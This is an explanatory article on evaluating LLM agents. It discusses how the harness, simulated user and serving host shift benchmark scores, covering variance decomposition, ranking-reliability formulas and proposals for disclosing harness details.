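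Six of the seven harnesses were the best choice for at least one model. Claude Code gave GPT-5.6 Luna its highest score and Kimi-K3 its lowest. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw but earned full credit less often.

Full-credit rates varied more than average scores. GLM-5.3's rate differed by 13.5 percentage points between its best and worst harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 9.1. Each combination ran only once per task, and overall about 26% of general runs earned full credit. At that rate, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven points between the best and worst of seven equally good harnesses. GLM-5.3's gap is much larger than that, but much of GPT-5.6 Sol's could be due to chance.

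One pair of runs shows how a small omission can lose an agent full credit. The agent had to collect documents from participants and remind anyone who had not sent theirs. One participant had supplied a revised CV and a declaration that was still valid. In Hermes, GPT-5.6 Luna downloaded only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent an unnecessary reminder. It later checked the files it had downloaded, but those were in order, so it didn't discover the mistake. In Goose, the same model kept both documents. One run in each harness is too few to tell whether Goose helped or the model was luckier.

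Yao, Tan and colleagues also tested whether choosing a separate harness for each model improves results. They chose the harnesses on one set of tasks and measured the benefit on others. Compared with using one good harness for every model, this raised the full-credit rate by only 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed the average score by no more than 0.14. A company has much more to gain from avoiding a poor match, such as Qwen with Goose, than from searching for the best harness for each model.

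### Splitting the variation in scores

These grids show that harnesses matter, but not how far to trust a ranking of models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question with a method from educational testing, where a pupil's mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as on the pupil. Its main data are 29,923 runs of 54 models (counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two) in 13 harnesses, from the nine benchmarks on Princeton's leaderboards.

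For each benchmark they start with the probability $p$ that a given model solves a given task in a given harness, and split its log-odds into parts:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta + u_T + u_M + u_H + u_{TM} + u_{TH} + u_{MH}$$

Here $\beta$ is the overall average. The terms $u_T$, $u_M$ and $u_H$ describe how easy the task is, how good the model is and how helpful the harness is. The paired terms describe combinations. For example, $u_{MH}$ is positive if a harness suits a particular model better than expected from the quality of each.

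The next step is to estimate how much each term varies. The data for the airline section of τ-bench cover 23 models and three harnesses, but not every combination.

| Source of variation in the airline section | Share |
|---|---|
| Task | 24.4% |
| Harness | 18.0% |
| Task and harness together | 10.1% |
| Model | 3.5% |
| Task and model together | 3.3% |
| Model and harness together | 2.0% |
| Everything else, including luck | 38.6% |

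The model accounts for only 3.5% of the variation. That doesn't mean that models hardly matter. These are single results on single tasks, and much of the rest averages out over many tasks. What counts is how much remains after averaging. If each model attempts $t$ tasks in each of $h$ harnesses, the reliability of the ranking of models is

$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{TM}^2}{t} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{h} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{th}}$$

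Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one term, and $\sigma_e^2$ covers everything else. A value of 1 would mean that a new test with different tasks and harnesses of the same kind would rank the models identically. The formula omits two large sources of variance, task difficulty and harness quality, because an easy task or a good harness raises every model's score and doesn't affect the ranking if all the models share it.

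For someone comparing finished agents, each a particular model in a particular harness, the harness is part of what they want to measure. Its variance then moves into the numerator:

$$R_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_H^2+\sigma_{MH}^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_H^2+\sigma_{MH}^2+\left(\sigma_{TM}^2+\sigma_{TH}^2+\sigma_e^2\right)/t}$$

Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of such pairs and from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models. In the airline section, it was 0.944 for pairs and 0.572 for models. Unlimited tasks would raise the figure for models to 0.669, the largest improvement that extra tasks could bring on any of the nine benchmarks.

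The variance shares in the table show where the limit comes from. The published values match the formula for a test in a single harness. Putting the average shares into it gives slightly different figures from those of Hardy and colleagues, who computed the reliability for each plausible set of variances and took the median, but it lets one compare designs:

| Test of each model | Runs | Reliability of the model ranking |
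|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks in one harness | 50 | 0.55 |
| 150 tasks in one harness | 150 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited tasks in one harness | – | 0.64 |
| 50 tasks in each of three harnesses | 150 | 0.78 |

Both 150-run designs take about the same effort, but the one with three harnesses gives a much more reliable ranking. Adding harnesses averages out the advantage a model gets from one that happens to suit it, which adding tasks can't do.

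The estimates for harnesses are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three. A conventional, non-Bayesian method puts the harness share in the airline section at 4.4% instead of 18.0%. One of the three airline harnesses is also the few-shot agent that Princeton withdrew because its prompt contained test tasks. Hardy and colleagues list it among their harnesses and don't describe removing it. The leaked answers would make that harness look better than it is, which would increase the variation between harnesses and probably inflate the 0.944 for pairs. The leak's effect on the ranking of models is harder to predict because it depends on whether some models used the examples more than others.

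A low value can occur because the models are nearly equal, in which case $\sigma_M^2$ is small and no test could rank them reliably. Even when the ranking is reliable, the scores may not be. A more lenient harness or an easier set of tasks could raise every agent's score by ten points without changing their order, and this would matter to an airline that required a success rate of at least 90%. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were consistently less reliable than rankings.

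They recommend spreading evaluation over several benchmarks when making general claims about models. With the same number of tasks, the projected reliability of the model ranking was about 0.44 on one benchmark and 0.75 across all nine.

### When the harness matters less

In some tests the harness hardly affects scores. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sorting scattered notes, issue reports and design proposals into folders, and compared the result with how the original sources had organised them. Nine models ran in five harnesses on 150 tasks. The average effect of a harness ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points out of 100, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. For seven of the nine models, the best and worst harness were at most 2.3 points apart. Three identical runs of one agent had averages up to 0.4 points apart, so some of the harness effects may be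 noise.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They tested three models with three harnesses on 100 software repair tasks, running each combination twice. Unlike the minimal harness, the improved one shortened old material in the prompt and retried failed tool calls. The full harness also checked every step, detected loops and could return to an earlier state.

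| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. But the researchers had picked models that were close together on a leaderboard and deliberately built different harnesses, and both choices raise the ratio. InfoOrgBench did nearly the reverse, with models ranging from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the far stronger GPT-6.1 Sol and five harnesses that were all complete enough for its task, which mostly requires reading and moving files. The two results don't contradict each other, and neither ratio applies to agents in general.

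The table also shows that a large harness effect needn't change how models rank. Averaged over the three models, the harnesses scored 53.2%, 58.0% and 63.2%, so most of the effect was an improvement that all the models shared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues emphasise that the order of two models reversed in six out of nine comparisons between harnesses. If the models were equally good and their order was random each time, about half of the nine comparisons would reverse. Six reversals are therefore unsurprising for models this close, and aren't good evidence that particular harnesses suit particular models.

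*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) provides stronger evidence of that. It tested five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, with the same serving software, context window and time limit for all the models. The harness and its match with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. On questions about long patient histories, Gemma4-26B scored 0.77 in Codex and 0.49 in ZeroClaw. The histories were longer than the model could read at once, so the agent had to find the relevant passages in files.

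The harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent answered at all than in how good its answers were on questions it answered in every harness. This fits the ProcLLM runs, where task networks probably helped partly by getting the agent past an obstacle in the harness.

Changing the harness can't help much if the model is unable to do the task. On the clinical data workflows in *MedicalHarness*, Gemma4-26B scored between 0.00 and 0.01 in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw, Hermes and Codex. Strong models seem to be less affected by an unhelpful harness. In Harness-Bench, the scores of models with higher averages varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). This pattern was weaker for full-credit rates, which still varied by nine points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on average.

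So the harness is less of a concern when the task is short, the tools are simple, the models' scores are far apart and every harness offers the basics. But only a few points usually separate the models at the top of a leaderboard. On SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same harness. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

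### The simulated user and the host

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as τ-bench's simulated customer in every run, so their experiment isolates the effect of the harness but can't show that of the customer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also one of the three agents, which may have helped it if a model interprets text in its own style best, much as each WebVoyager judge favoured the agent that ran on its own model.

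The reasoning behind the variance analysis also applies to the simulated user. A user who volunteers the travel date and the payment card makes the task easier for every agent, which raises the scores but doesn't necessarily change the agents' order. A user whose style suits one agent better than another can change the order, and only testing with more kinds of user, rather than more tasks, will correct that. Repeating the runs averages out differences in how the user behaves from run to run. The analysis by Hardy and colleagues has no separate term for the simulated user, so it counts this variation under "everything else", the largest share in the airline section.

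The published airline scores for GPT-5 don't isolate the effect of the simulated customer, because the testers who used different customers also used different versions of the tasks and different limits. A clean test would change only the customer and keep the agent, harness and tasks the same. People could also play the customer, working from the same written instructions so that the answer key still applied. They might misread a line, forget the second request or lose patience, and an airline's agent has to handle all of these.

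The host is the company whose computers run the model. A developer who releases an open-weight model has no control over how others serve it. To save memory, a host may store the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which makes them less precise. Hosts can also differ in how they limit output or convert the model's text into tool calls. Two agents with the same model name may therefore behave differently.

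Zhang, Motaali and colleagues happened to run Llama-3.3-70B through two providers, one using 16-bit numbers and the other 8-bit. It scored zero on the trade records both times, so the lower precision didn't cause the zero, but a smaller effect of precision can't be detected when a model fails completely. The researchers also set the randomness of the output to zero wherever they could. GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 didn't allow this and ran at their providers' defaults, which may partly explain the variation between those two models' runs.

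Comparing hosts, as OpenRouter does with the airline tasks, takes many runs because results can change between identical runs. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its 15 shop tasks, two results (about 13%) changed. If that rate is typical, measuring the difference between two hosts to within five percentage points takes about 200 pairs of runs, or four pairs on each of the 50 airline tasks. The same calculation applies to comparing two simulated users. A single pass through the benchmark could detect a host that breaks tool calls completely, but not one that makes the model slightly worse.

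Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by running all five models themselves. That is possible only with open-weight models. For closed models, a tester can at least record the provider, the date and the settings.

### What testers should disclose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "harness card". It would describe seven aspects of the harness:

- where the agent runs, and its limits on time and steps;
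- the tools, their specifications and their error messages;
- what the prompt contains, and how the harness shortens or retrieves old material;
- when the harness retries, hands over or stops;
- which records of the run it keeps;
- how it checks the agent's output;
- what the agent may do without a person's approval.

The card would mention that τ-bench's tool-calling harness ends the run after a malformed call, so readers could see that some failures might be formatting errors. It would make sense to add the simulated user and the model host, which matter for the same reason.

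A card shows a difference without measuring it, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept only two designs for comparing models. The tester can run every model in one disclosed harness, or run a grid that tests each model in each of several harnesses. The smallest grid has two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, limits and scoring throughout. They ask for the variance between harnesses, the variance between models and the number of ranking reversals. Models with close scores can change places by chance, so a count of reversals means little without repeated runs.

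A single harness requires fewer runs per task and is easy to understand, but somebody has to choose it, and it may suit one company's models. GPT-oss-120b, for example, is probably at a disadvantage in a harness that doesn't use OpenAI's format for tool calls. A grid avoids this problem but requires more runs per task, which a tester can offset by using fewer tasks. By the formula for the airline section, 20 tasks in each of three harnesses would rank models more reliably than 150 tasks in one, with less than half as many runs.

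An airline buying an agent needs it to work as a whole, and has no reason to care whether the model or the harness deserves the credit. Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree that this is the right way to choose a product. They object to leaderboards that list scores by model, which can lead readers to credit the model with results that depend on the harness. Similarly, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues consider τ-bench's scoring sound, but because the score changes with the harness, they accept it only as a measure of the model and harness together.

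The buyer's case is strong, and the variance analysis supports it, since rankings of complete agents were far more reliable than rankings of models. But the score applies only to the agent the testers ran. If the airline replaces the harness with its own, connects its own tools or moves the model to a cheaper host, it has a different agent. The airline would learn more from running two or three candidate models in its own harness, on its own requests, than from any published ranking.
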